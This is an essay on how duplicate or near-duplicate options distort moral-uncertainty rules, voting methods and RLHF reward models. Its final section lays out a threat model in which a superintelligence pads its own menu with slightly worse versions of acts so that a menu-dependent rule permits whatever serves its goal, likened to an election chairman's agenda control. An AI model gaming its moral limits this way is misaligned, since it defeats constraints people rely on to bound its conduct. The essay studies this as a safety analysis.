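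The Schulze method compares chains of victories, where a chain is as strong as its smallest victory. X ranks above Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain back. Alice's three ways of giving are tied, because a chain of strength 18 leads from each to every other. Eating out ranks below them, because no chain leads from it to any of them. *Cloning in Elections* reports that the Schulze method is independent of clones, and that ranked pairs is too, except in a small fraction of settings.

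With three options, both methods and Simpson–Kramer follow a proposal Condorcet made in 1785, according to *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024). In a three-way cycle, they disregard the smallest victory. For Jason, this is B's victory over C, so he should hire C, as MacAskill and colleagues think.

Nehring describes a case with four options in which the Schulze method selects an option that loses to two of its three rivals, and whose losses outweigh its one win. A lottery over the other three does better than the selected option against each of the four options.

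He suggests a more cautious rule, the essential set. It permits every option that has some chance of being chosen in a lottery over the options that no single option beats on average. For Jason, the lottery gives A a 20% chance and B and C 40% each, so he may still hire anyone. For Jane, it gives A a 1/7 chance and B and D 3/7 each, so the same options remain permissible as before. Unlike the uncovered set, the essential set always satisfies the outcast condition.

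### Which version wins

Independence of clones doesn't guarantee that the right version of an option wins. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example of 12 voters and two clones, A1 and A2.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A1, A2, B, C |
| 2 | A2, A1, B, C |
| 4 | B, C, A2, A1 |
| 3 | C, A2, A1, B |

The single transferable vote, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, is independent of clones. It removes A2, then C, then B, and elects A1, although nine of the 12 voters prefer A2 to A1.

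Composition consistency rules this out. It requires a rule to give the same result when applied to the full list as when it first chooses between groups of clones, treating each group as one option, and then chooses within the winning group. Berker and colleagues show that this is strictly stronger than independence of clones. Most of the clone-independent rules they examine fail it, but a variant of ranked pairs and a version of the uncovered set satisfy it.

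For rules that return lotteries, composition consistency also determines how clones share their chance of winning. In an example from *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), a rule gives options a and b a chance of 1/2 each when only these two are available. Between b and its clone b′ alone, it gives b a chance of 2/3. When all three are available, independence of clones requires only that a keep its 1/2. Composition consistency also requires that b get 1/3 and b′ get 1/6.

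Berker and colleagues describe a procedure that makes any rule composition-consistent, as long as the rule doesn't depend on the options' names. But if we used it on the Borda rule, Sophie would first choose between doing nothing and a group containing flicking and pushing, so she would do nothing. Berker and colleagues also prove that a rule that returns a full ranking, instead of a set of winners, can't satisfy a corresponding condition while treating all voters alike. This matters for MacAskill and colleagues, who want to rank options by appropriateness.

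### Becoming more confident in a theory

MacAskill and colleagues reject all Condorcet extensions because these rules violate Updating Consistency, the condition behind MacAskill's preference for the Borda rule. They think that when theories provide only rankings, the verdict should depend only on how highly the theories rank each option and how much credence the agent has in each theory. It would be perverse for more credence in a theory to count against the options it ranks highest.

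Suppose Jane hears new arguments for thoroughgoing non-consequentialism, and her credence in it rises from 1/16 to 5/20. Her other credences fall in proportion, to 5/20, 3/20, 3/20 and 4/20, in the same order as before. The margins, now in twentieths, are as follows.

| Option | Over A | Over B | Over C | Over D | Biggest defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 2 | −10 | 10 |
| B | −2 | – | 4 | −2 | 2 |
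| C | −2 | −4 | – | 8 | 4 |
| D | 10 | 2 | −8 | – | 8 |

The Simpson–Kramer method selected D before the change in credence, but now selects B, as do ranked pairs and the Schulze method. Yet the theory that gained credence ranks D above B. Under the Borda rule, the same change moves Jane from A, which this theory ranks last, to D, which it ranks second.

This defect extends beyond these three methods. MacAskill and colleagues cite Hervé Moulin's proof that every Condorcet extension violates the corresponding condition for elections, which says that adding a voter with the same preferences as an existing one shouldn't make the result worse according to those preferences.

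Tarsney replies that the uncovered set mostly avoids this objection. In Jane's case, A covers B after the update and B no longer covers C, so the permissible set changes from A, B and D to A, C and D. Jane loses an option that the theory ranks third and gains the one it ranks first.

But the same exchange can also produce a worse result for the theory that gains credence. If Jane starts from her original credences and instead becomes more confident in partialist consequentialism, from 3/16 to 6/19, D now beats B by 10 to 9, and the permissible set again changes from A, B and D to A, C and D. Partialist consequentialism ranks C last, so its extra credence has made its worst option permissible in place of a better one. The harm is limited because its two top-ranked options, D and A, remain permissible. A rule that returns a single winner can't limit the harm in this way.

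Changing credences raise another problem, which the uncovered set doesn't reduce. Suppose Jason is about to settle a philosophical question and thinks its two possible answers equally likely. One answer would leave him with the credences he had earlier, so the three applicants would form a cycle and he could hire any of them. The other would leave him with credence 0.55 in a theory that ranks C, then B, then A, and 0.45 in one that ranks B, then C, then A. He would then have to hire C. Hiring C would therefore be permissible after either answer. But his present credences are the average of those two sets of credences, so B beats C by 52.5 to 47.5 and A by 65 to 35. Since B is the Condorcet winner, he may hire only B until he knows the answer.

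The decisive methods are worse, since they require him to hire B now but to hire C once he learns more, whatever he learns. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* reports a 1978 theorem by Young and Levenglick that no Condorcet extension satisfies the general principle violated here. Nehring identifies this principle with the sure-thing principle of decision theory. The Borda rule satisfies it, and in this case selects C both now and after he learns more.

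### Approval voting

Approval voting requires less information than any of these methods, since it uses only which options each theory approves of. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) classifies My Favourite Option as a form of approval voting.

The main attraction is that approval doesn't require a complete ranking. A theory might approve of both an honest act and a kind one while holding that they can't be compared. The Borda rule has trouble with such theories because it depends on how options rank against each other. Tarsney even suggests that the essential feature of a moral theory is that it sorts options into the permissible and the impermissible. An extreme libertarian theory might sort options this way without ranking them any further.

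Newberry and Ord's example is Kira, who is choosing her dinner. She has these credences:

- utilitarianism that counts only humans, 40%: permits only the pork pie
- utilitarianism that also counts vertebrates, 30%: permits only linguine with clams
- utilitarianism that counts all animals, 10%: permits only lentil curry
- a ban on eating pork, 20%: permits linguine or curry

The linguine wins with 50%, against 40% for the pie and 30% for the curry. If the restaurant offers the linguine with two sauces, the linguine can lose to the pie, as giving lost to eating out in Alice's case. This can happen only if one of the two theories that permit linguine accepts only the first sauce and the other theory accepts only the second.

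The effect of adding an option depends on the standard for approval. If each theory applies a fixed standard, a new dish doesn't change any other dish's total, and the rule satisfies all three consistency conditions. If each theory approves only of the best dish available, a new dish can take support from the old ones. But fixed standards also have a drawback: a theory that rejects everything on the menu has no influence, even if it implies that some options are much worse than others.

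### Bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat theories as negotiators instead of voters and apply Nash's bargaining solution. The solution starts from a disagreement point, which is the result if negotiations fail. An option's gain on a theory is how much better it is than the disagreement point, according to that theory. We raise each gain to the power of the agent's credence in that theory, multiply the results, and choose the option with the highest product. Lotteries between options also count as options.

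The theories must provide interval scales, but the scales need not match. Doubling one theory's numbers multiplies every product by the same factor, so the winner stays the same. Adding an exact duplicate of an option also has no effect, because its product is the same as the original's. A slightly different version has a slightly different product. But the verdict also depends on the disagreement point, which whoever sets the menu may be able to change.

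In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Abdullah runs a grant programme and receives four applications. We can suppose he has equal credence in the two theories.

| Project | Utilitarianism for all animals | Utilitarianism for humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

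They think it very plausible that Abdullah should decide as if the fourth application, for the rat experiments, had never arrived. But if the disagreement point gives each theory the lowest value on its list, this application changes which project gets the money, even though nobody would fund it. Without the rat experiments, the disagreement point is (10, 0). The gains from eradicating the disease are then 5 and 9, with a product of 45, while each of the other two projects has a product of 0. With equal credences, these products rank the projects the same way as the full formula. With the rat experiments, the point is (−50, 0), and cash transfers beat eradicating the disease by 600 to 585.

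Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would solve this by ignoring dominated options when setting the disagreement point. An option is dominated if another option is better on at least one theory and worse on none. They note that we could restrict variance voting in the same way. Ignoring dominated options removes the influence of the rat experiments, but Abdullah's verdict would still depend on a project that he wasn't going to fund. If the charity that wanted to make cash transfers withdrew, the disagreement point would move from (10, 0) to (15, 0), and he would have to toss a coin between the leaflets and eradicating the disease.

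To avoid this, the disagreement point must stay fixed when options are added or removed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention "doing nothing" as a possibility, but someone must then specify what counts as doing nothing.

The bargaining approach also depends on how we divide decisions. Jenny can kill one person or let two die. She can also give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory. The two theories value the combinations of these choices as follows.

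| Combination | Utilitarianism | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny makes one decision about all four combinations, she should let the two die and reduce extinction risk. This follows each theory on the question where its stakes are highest. If she makes two separate decisions, a theory's loss on one can't be offset by its gain on the other, and she should toss a fair coin for each. The average score on each theory is then 0 instead of 9, and there is a 25% chance that she kills someone and helps the homeless, which scores −9 on both theories.

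Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a serious problem because nobody can treat a whole life as one decision. Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids it when all the theories agree that the issues are separable, because the scores for separate decisions then add up. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that the bargaining approach is inferior to at least one version of that rule.

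### A parliament of theories

Newberry and Ord develop Nick Bostrom's idea that an agent can imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates may trade votes and propose compromises. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even large majorities have a reason to bargain with minorities. In Kira's case, Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the lentil curry, since nobody objects to it strongly.

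A real lottery would handle duplicates well. In the earlier case of Alice's two ways of giving, 40 delegates would favour eating out, 30 open giving and 30 anonymous giving. She would have a 60% chance of giving, whether or not her list divided giving into two versions.

The deception removes this protection. Delegates who favour giving have little reason to unite behind one version when they expect a lottery. If the 30 who prefer anonymous giving voted for open giving instead, the lottery would still give a 60% chance that Alice gives, and they would be less likely to get their preferred version. But if they don't unite, eating out wins with 40 votes to 30 for each version of giving. Unless some other deal unites them, the parliament splits the vote just as My Favourite Option does.

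Adding an option can improve the parliament's decision if the new option is a compromise that more delegates can accept. The delegates can add such options themselves while negotiating. Newberry and Ord otherwise leave it to common sense which motions come before the parliament.

They acknowledge that the parliament can still choose A over B, B over C and C over A in separate decisions. Separate votes can also produce a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another available series, as in Jenny's case. A single vote on all the agent's decisions would prevent this but would be too complicated to offer much guidance.

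### When another option falls between two versions

The clone-independent rules can promise that duplicates won't matter because no theory places another option between two clones. Suppose Alice can eat out or give openly, and has these credences:

- 0.3 in a theory that values giving mainly as an example to others: give openly, then eat out
- 0.4 in a theory that favours looking after oneself: eat out, then give openly
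- 0.3 in a theory that values humility and generosity: give openly, then eat out

Giving openly wins by 60 to 40. She then realises that she can also give anonymously. The first theory ranks giving anonymously just below eating out, because giving anonymously sets no example. The second ranks it between eating out and giving openly, and the third ranks it first. The second and third theories therefore rank the two ways of giving next to each other, but the first ranks eating out between them.

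| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Give openly against eat out | 60 to 40 |
| Eat out against give anonymously | 70 to 30 |
| Give anonymously against give openly | 70 to 30 |

The three options now form a cycle with the same structure as one that Newberry and Ord use. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method disregard the smallest victory, giving openly over eating out, so under both Alice should eat out. The uncovered set, which contained only giving openly, now contains all three options, so adding a second way of giving has made it permissible for her to give nothing.

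Even a very small credence in the theory that separates the two ways of giving can change the result if the other theories are closely balanced. With credences of 0.02, 0.495 and 0.485, giving openly beats eating out by 50.5 to 49.5 when those are the only two options. As before, adding anonymous giving makes ranked pairs and the Schulze method select eating out. The theory with 2% credence may rate the three options almost equally, but a pairwise comparison records only which option a theory prefers, not by how much.

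## Duplicate and reworded alternatives in present AI systems

Many chatbots learn what to say from pairwise comparisons. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers collect possible answers to a prompt, many of them written by a language model. Human annotators then see two answers at a time and choose the one they prefer. The developers use these choices to fit a reward model, usually a neural network, that scores each answer. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

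Annotators disagree, as moral theories do, so the reward model has to combine their preferences. We can treat the annotators as voters and the answers as options, and ask how nearly identical answers affect the result.

### From choices to scores

Developers usually assume that annotators choose with some randomness. If an annotator's rewards for two answers are r(x) and r(y), she chooses x with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))). She is equally likely to choose either answer if she values them equally, and chooses x about 91% of the time if her reward for x is higher by ln 10 (about 2.3). The developers fit the single set of scores that makes the recorded choices most probable. They also penalise large scores (regularisation), which keeps the scores finite.

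If all annotators had the same rewards and made enough choices, the mix of answers would hardly matter, because one set of scores could match the results for every pair. But if most annotators choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, no set of scores can reproduce the cycle. The fitted scores are then a compromise, and pairs that appear more often have more influence on them.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that this compromise depends on each answer's average win rate, which is how often annotators choose it, averaged over the answers it could face. When every pair counts equally, this rate equals the rate that the fitted scores predict, plus a fixed multiple of the answer's own score. The fitted scores therefore rank answers by average win rate, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023. This is the Borda ranking, so standard reward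 models share the Borda rule's sensitivity to clones.

### The restaurant with two floors

Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a group choosing where to eat. A Chinese restaurant has 52% of the votes and an Indian restaurant has 48%. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are then counted as separate options and its supporters split evenly, each floor gets 26% and the Indian restaurant wins. Conitzer and colleagues think such duplicates are rare among restaurants but may be common among a chatbot's answers.

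Their example uses plurality voting, though. In a reward model, adding the second floor would not make the Indian restaurant win. If the people who prefer Indian food are also evenly divided between the floors, each floor wins 52% of its comparisons with the Indian restaurant and 50% with the other floor. Each floor's average is therefore 51%, against 48% for the Indian restaurant.

Adding a slightly worse version of the losing option is more dangerous. Suppose the Chinese restaurant is a single option, but the Indian restaurant is split into two options, a good table and one near the kitchen. The Chinese restaurant wins 52% of its comparisons with either table. If people choose the good table over the one near the kitchen q% of the time, the good table's average win rate is (48 + q)/2. The Indian restaurant therefore wins if q is above 56, although most people would still rather eat Chinese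 food.

### Exact and approximate clones

Procaccia and colleagues represent each answer by a list of numbers describing its features. For text, these numbers can come from an embedding, which gives similar texts similar numbers. Two answers are exact clones if their numbers are identical, and approximate clones if their numbers are close. Each annotator's reward is the same for exact clones. For any two answers, the researchers assume that an annotator's rewards differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the answers' lists of numbers.

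A method is then robust to approximate clones if we can choose any tolerance, however small, and find a distance that meets two conditions:

- adding an answer within that distance of an existing one changes no existing score by more than the tolerance
- the new answer and the one it resembles have scores within the tolerance of each other

The definition applies only when the data match how often the whole population would make each choice. With less data, a near-duplicate can add useful information because it gives annotators another chance to show what they prefer.

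This definition requires the answers themselves to be similar, whereas Tideman's definition of clones uses only rankings. It also limits changes to every score, not just changes of winner. Chatbots learn from the scores of many answers, so changes to lower scores can matter too.

The standard fit fails this test even for exact clones. In the paper's proof, 40% of annotators rank A, then B, then C; 30% rank C, then A, then B; and 30% rank B, then C, then A. Each annotator's first, second and third choices have rewards of ln 100, ln 10 and 0. The table gives the resulting win rates, with each average taken over the other answers on the list.

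| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average with one C | Average with two Cs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 64% | 45% | 54.5% | 51.4% |
| B | 36% | – | 64% | 50.0% | 54.6% |
| C | 55% | 36% | – | 45.5% | 47.0% |

A has the highest score when there is one copy of C, but B does when there are two. The second copy gives B another comparison that it usually wins and A another that it usually loses, although the annotators' preferences have not changed. More generally, if A and B have equal shares of the remaining answers, B overtakes A once copies of C make up more than about 42% of the list.

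Developers can easily deal with exact clones by merging their data before fitting the scores. Procaccia and colleagues think approximate clones matter more, because a language model is unlikely to write exactly the same answer twice but may easily replace an adjective with a synonym. They also argue that merging can't solve this problem. A similarity cut-off would create sudden changes of its own, since a small difference in wording could decide whether two answers count as one or two.

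### Weights from the space of answers

Their solution gives each answer a weight equal to the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer on the list. In their illustration, the possible answers fill a square with sides of length 1, and the list contains three answers at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). A fourth answer then appears at (0.9, 1).

| Answer | Weight before | Weight after |
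|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The new answer takes almost all the weight of the one it resembles, but their combined weight rises only from 0.375 to 0.42. In the fit, each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. The method resembles weighting options by size, and it specifies where the sizes come from.

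Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighted fit is robust to approximate clones. In their proof, the permitted distance between the new answer and the old one is proportional to the square of the largest change allowed in the scores, so halving that change requires the two answers to be four times as close. The permitted distance also depends on the other answers on the list.

The guarantee helps little when people care about a small difference between options. If the Chinese restaurant has weight 1/2 and each Indian table has 1/4, the Indian restaurant still wins once people choose the good table more than 58% of the time, instead of 56%. This is consistent with the theorem, because people would choose two sufficiently similar tables almost equally often. But a missing "not" in medical advice could make an answer dangerous while hardly changing its embedding. The theorem would then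 apply only to answers much closer together than the versions with and without the "not".

Pairwise choices may not reveal the average of the annotators' actual rewards. One might prefer to use that average because exact duplicates don't affect it. Doing so would be like maximising expected choiceworthiness. Suppose every annotator's reward for B is 0.69 higher than for A. They choose B two-thirds of the time. If instead half the annotators prefer B by 6.9 and the other half prefer A by 0.69, they again choose B two-thirds of the time overall, but B's average lead is now about 3.1. A method that uses only these choices has to give the same scores in both cases. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the resulting error can be arbitrarily large, although comparisons among more answers can sometimes provide the missing information.

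### Food, art and romance

They also tested both methods on answers to the request "Describe Paris". OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote the answers and played the annotators, who had these interests:

- 40% really liked romance, were mildly interested in art and were very uninterested in food
- 30% really liked food, were mildly interested in romance and were very uninterested in art
- 30% really liked art, were mildly interested in food and were very uninterested in romance

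The first dataset contained 1,000 comparisons between answers that focused on food, art or romance, with the topics picked at random. The second also had 1,000 comparisons but added restaurants as a fourth topic, so about half of the answers, rather than a third, concerned food. Small neural networks were trained on each dataset, and the results were averaged over 20 runs.

With the standard fit, romance had the highest average score in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second. We would expect this from the three-answer example (with romance as A, art as B and food as C), because food's share rose from below 42% to above it. With the weighted fit, the average scores changed little and romance stayed first.

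To compute the weights, they had to decide what counts as a possible answer. They first used a cube in a space with 1,500 dimensions, although they acknowledge that many points in it may not correspond to any reasonable answer. They then tried a smaller region around the answers in the dataset, and romance again came first with and without the clones. This agreement is encouraging, but neither region is based on what the annotators value, so someone has to choose the region, just as someone has to choose the sizes of Sophie's options.

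The experiment shows that duplicates can change which topic a reward model scores highest, not that they often do. Procaccia and colleagues chose the annotators and topics to produce the effect, and they note that answers to a plain request to describe Paris might be more balanced. Their theorem assumes many comparisons between each pair of answers, but each answer in the experiment appeared only once.

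### Trolley problems on a grid

Reward models combine people's preferences, but we can also build agents that combine moral theories. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained simple simulated agents to do this as they moved around a grid and faced trolley problems. Each theory had its own reward function, and the designers set the agent's credence in each theory.

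One method is a form of variance voting. The agent estimates how good each action is according to each theory, taking into account what it would do afterwards. It then rescales each theory's estimates using their average variance across the situations it meets, and picks the action with the highest credence-weighted total.

To test for irrelevant alternatives, they added a "doomsday" action that harms a very large number of people. Suppose five people are on the main track. The theories then assign these values:

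| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the trolley, killing one | −1 | −1 |
| Do nothing, killing five | −5 | 0 |
| Doomsday | −300 | −10 |

If this were the agent's only decision and doomsday were unavailable, it would switch the trolley whenever its credence in utilitarianism was above 50%. With doomsday available, it would do so only above about 89%. The threshold rises because most of utilitarianism's influence now counts against doomsday, which deontology also opposes. The trained agents averaged the variance over many situations, so their cut-offs were different, but adding doomsday also made them do nothing in many cases where they had previously switched the trolley.

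We could delete doomsday from the list of options, since both theories rank it worst. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggested ignoring such options. But Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a third theory that favoured doomsday would bring it back onto the list, even if the agent had very little credence in that theory. They also suggest counting only the actions the agent takes, but leave this for future work.

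Unused actions can even prevent the agent from settling on a policy. In another of their examples, an agent with equal credence in two theories must first go left or right. One theory favours left and the other favours right by the same amount. If the agent goes left, it faces a second choice in which both theories rank the same action higher, but the gap between that action and the unused one is larger under the theory that favours left. This raises that theory's average variance and reduces its influence, so the agent switches to going right. The same then happens in reverse, and the agent keeps going back and forth.

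### Two movements with the same result

Ecoffet and Lehman took care to avoid counting theories twice. They considered a system in which a theory's vote is the square root of its credence. If deontology has a credence of 0.4 and utilitarianism has 0.6, deontology loses by 0.63 to 0.77. If we divide deontology into two equally likely forms that agree about the case, their votes add up to 0.89 and deontology wins. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore give each theory the same voting budget, then multiply its votes by its credence.

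They did not test duplicated actions, but their variance formula weights every action equally. We can see the effect in another of their trolley problems. The agent can push a man and kill one person, switch the trolley and kill two, or do nothing and kill X. If X is 5, the values are as follows.

| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Switch the trolley | −2 | −1 |
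| Do nothing | −5 | 0 |

Both theories have the same variance here. If this is the agent's only decision and its credence in utilitarianism is 0.74, it switches the trolley. If two different movements would each let the agent push the man, deontology's variance is higher and utilitarianism's is lower, so the agent pushes him. Nothing morally relevant has changed, although the reversal occurs only when the agent's credence in utilitarianism is between about 0.734 and 0.75.

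Such duplicates arise easily in software. Ecoffet and Lehman's agents always have four movements (up, down, left and right), and walking into the edge of the grid leaves them where they are. In a corner, two of the four movements have the same result. A robot that could move left at ten different speeds would have the same problem.

Their other method, Nash voting, lets each theory spend a limited budget of votes for or against actions. Doomsday did not change the behavior of agents that used this method. But in the problem with three actions, these agents almost never chose the compromise of switching the trolley, because each theory put its votes where they would best defeat the other. The agents' training was also often unstable.

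Choosing a theory at random for each decision would avoid some of these problems, and duplicates don't affect this method the way they affect variance voting. Ecoffet and Lehman reject it because of a different doomsday case, in which a theory with credence 0.001 favours shutting down the internet forever and all the others strongly oppose it. An agent that draws a theory at every step has about a 63% chance of shutting the internet down within 1,000 steps.

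*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) presents a planning algorithm for moral theories that may evaluate outcomes in different ways, such as by numerical value or by duties. The algorithm uses Sven-Ove Hansson's hypothetical retrospection, in which an agent considers whether it could defend a decision after seeing how it turned out. The paper's test case is whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

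In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) say that for a reinforcement-learning agent's action to be right, it must belong to the best policy according to a moral reward function. An action is then wrong if it is even slightly worse than the best. The same assumption made near-duplicates troublesome for My Favourite Option. They also object that the only justification available for such an agent's decisions is that they maximised the reward. In the Paris experiment, that justification would not reveal that art came first because of the number of answers about restaurants.

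### Unstable answers and menu-dependent rules

A language model's verdict about which option is permissible could change for two reasons. The model might be unstable, giving different answers when we repeat the question, reword it or reorder the options. Or it might combine moral considerations in a way that depends on which options are on the menu. An explicit rule can have the second problem without the first. For example, the Borda rule always gives the same verdict on the same menu, but its verdict on two options can depend on which other options are included.

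The Paris experiment shows how to tell the two apart. The model playing the annotators had to reply with the number of the answer it preferred. Suppose it sometimes chose the first answer regardless of content. Because the order of the topics was random, this would have moved every win rate closer to 50% but left romance ahead of art. Only a change in the mix of answers would put art first.

We could test moral verdicts in a similar way. First, we would ask a model the same question many times, with the same options in different orders, and record how often its verdict changes. We would then split an option and see whether the verdict changes more often. To test the effect of adding an option instead, we would describe the new option in both versions of the question but say in one that it is unavailable, so that the model has the same information each time.

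We could not infer from even a clear effect which rule the model had used, if any, without also knowing its credences and each theory's assessment of the options. The Paris experiment used small reward models and simulated annotators, and the trolley experiments used agents on a grid, so neither tested a deployed system.

Conitzer and colleagues propose systems in which the voting rule would be explicit. In one, ethical principles serve as the voters. Annotators rate answers by how well they satisfy each principle, and the system learns to predict these ratings and to combine them. In another, a language model generates many possible answers to each user's question. The system predicts how a representative group of people would rate them, holds a simulated vote and returns the winner.

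Under the second proposal, duplicates would matter for every reply, because the model generates the candidates. If the simulated voters had the preferences in the table of win rates and used the Borda rule, the reply would depend on how often the model happened to write about food. The voters would choose an answer about romance from a batch divided equally among food, art and romance, but an answer about art if half the batch were about food.

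## A superintelligence that lists its own options

A chatbot that writes its own candidate answers can change which one wins a vote, but only by accident. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in almost every field, might have a reason to prefer one list of options to another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed that such a system could do what people want within the limits of what morality permits. If the system uses a menu-dependent rule to work out those limits, the limits may depend on how it describes its own options.

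### Moral rightness and moral permissibility

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks what goal we should give an AI that we may be unable to correct later. We would probably make mistakes if we wrote out all our values, so he considers goals that leave the AI to work out the details. One is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", under which the AI does what humanity would agree it wanted if people knew more and had much longer to think. Another is moral rightness, under which the AI uses its intelligence to find out what is morally right and does it. Katja Grace notes in *Superintelligence 24* (2015) that this second goal requires moral realism, here the view that there are moral facts to discover, though we could tell the AI to do something else if there are none.

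An AI that does what is morally right could be terrible for us. Suppose hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so that an act is permissible only if no other feasible act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then turn the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains aren't an efficient way to produce pleasure, so we would probably all die.

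Bostrom's less demanding proposal would have the AI take the morally permissible act that humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer. He adds that the AI should follow the intended meaning of this instruction, and shut itself down in a controlled way if part of it has no clear meaning. The proposal leaves plenty of room for what people want if morality consists of a few constraints, but almost none if only the best act is ever permissible, as hedonistic utilitarianism holds.

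Bostrom would be inclined to keep the Milky Way for people and their descendants and give the other hundred billion galaxies to hedonium. He thinks this is compatible with placing great weight on morality, because it achieves nearly all of the possible good. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, replies that the choice affects only the Milky Way, so what happens elsewhere is irrelevant to it. Keeping the galaxy might mean that 10²⁴ beings thrive there instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He compares Bostrom's argument to justifying a murder by pointing out that more than seven billion other people are still alive.

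This is partly a disagreement about how to divide the options. Suppose a theory permits any act that achieves at least 99% of the best available result. If the AI makes one decision about a hundred billion galaxies, it is allowed to set aside a billion of them for people. If it decides about one galaxy at a time, it is not allowed to set aside any, because each time it would give up almost all the value available in that decision. An AI that wants to keep galaxies for people therefore has a reason to decide about all the galaxies at once.

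### Why the AI needs a rule

Both proposals assume that the AI can find out what morality requires. It might be much better at this than we are, but Grace leaves open whether an efficient algorithm could discover moral truths. Until the AI is certain, it has to decide what counts as permissible given its credences.

Suppose a superintelligence has credence 0.3 in hedonistic utilitarianism and 0.7 in a common-sense theory that forbids killing everyone. Under the every-theory rule, nothing is permissible, because hedonistic utilitarianism permits only making hedonium and the common-sense theory forbids it. Under the any-theory rule, making hedonium is permissible, and it would still be permissible if the credence in hedonistic utilitarianism were one in a million. The any-theory rule might also permit the AI to exterminate all sentient life. Häggström raises the possibility that every life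 contains more suffering than pleasure, in which case hedonistic utilitarianism would require extermination. The AI would not have to do either of these things, since people would presumably prefer something else, but the moral limit would not prevent it from doing them.

The instruction to shut down has the same gap. If the AI is 60% confident that there are moral facts, it needs some way to decide whether that is enough to continue. Shutting down is also one of its options, and some theories might forbid it if the AI were about to save many lives.

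### The argument

The worry about such a system has four steps.

1. Under many rules, which acts are permissible depends on how the menu divides the agent's options.
2. The AI writes the menu.
3. The AI pursues a goal, and the permissible set limits how it may do so.
4. So the AI can advance its goal by dividing its options in a way that makes the most useful acts permissible.

Suppose an AI runs the railway in Oddie's trolley case, has the same credences as Sophie and follows the Borda rule. If it lists one way to do each thing, it should flick the switch. If diverting the train would interfere with its goal, it can list two ways to flick the switch, and doing nothing then wins by 60 to 50. If it would rather divert the train and its list already includes both ways to flick the switch, it can add a second way to push the man. Flicking the switch then wins by 120 to 80. Both lists are accurate,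 and the AI hasn't misrepresented any moral theory.

The AI still can't make pushing the man permissible, whatever other options it lists. Every theory ranks flicking the switch at least as high as pushing him, and two rank it higher, so flicking the switch will always have the better Borda score.

But an option that even one theory ranks first is less secure. Suppose the AI has credence c in a theory that favours B and credence 1 − c in one that favours A. It adds n slightly worse versions of B, which both theories rank immediately below B. A then scores (1 − 2c)(n + 1) and B scores n − (1 − 2c), so B wins when n is greater than (1 − 2c)/c.

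| Credence in the theory that favours B | Worse versions needed for B to win |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 99 |
| One in a million | 999,999 |

Nobody would write out a million slightly worse ways to do something, but a computer program easily could.

We might try to block the fourth step by treating the choice of a list as an act that must itself be permissible. The AI would then need a list of possible lists, and the same problem would arise there. In the trolley case, every list leads either to doing nothing or to flicking the switch, so the AI should choose one that leads to doing nothing, by 60 to 40. But if it adds a slower way of writing a list that leads to flicking the switch, and every theory ranks this just below the faster way, a list that leads to flicking the switch wins by 80 to 40.

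### Agenda control

People who run elections can have a similar power over the result. *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1992) studies what a chairman can achieve by how he runs the vote, for example by choosing the order in which voters consider the alternatives. Rothe's *Preference Aggregation by Voting* formally states one of the problems from that paper. Some candidates are already running, others could join them, and we know how every voter ranks all of them. The problem is to decide whether the chairman can make his favourite the only winner by adding some of the extra candidates.

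The AI's extra candidates are further versions of its options, and its favourite is the option that best serves its goal. A human chairman would have to find out how people will vote, but the AI already knows its credences and how each theory ranks the options.

Bartholdi and colleagues find that some voting rules resist control in practice because working out how to control them takes too much computation. This offers little protection against a superintelligence. A problem that is hard in general can still have many easy cases, and the AI needs to solve only the case it faces, which in the trolley problem takes just one extra option.

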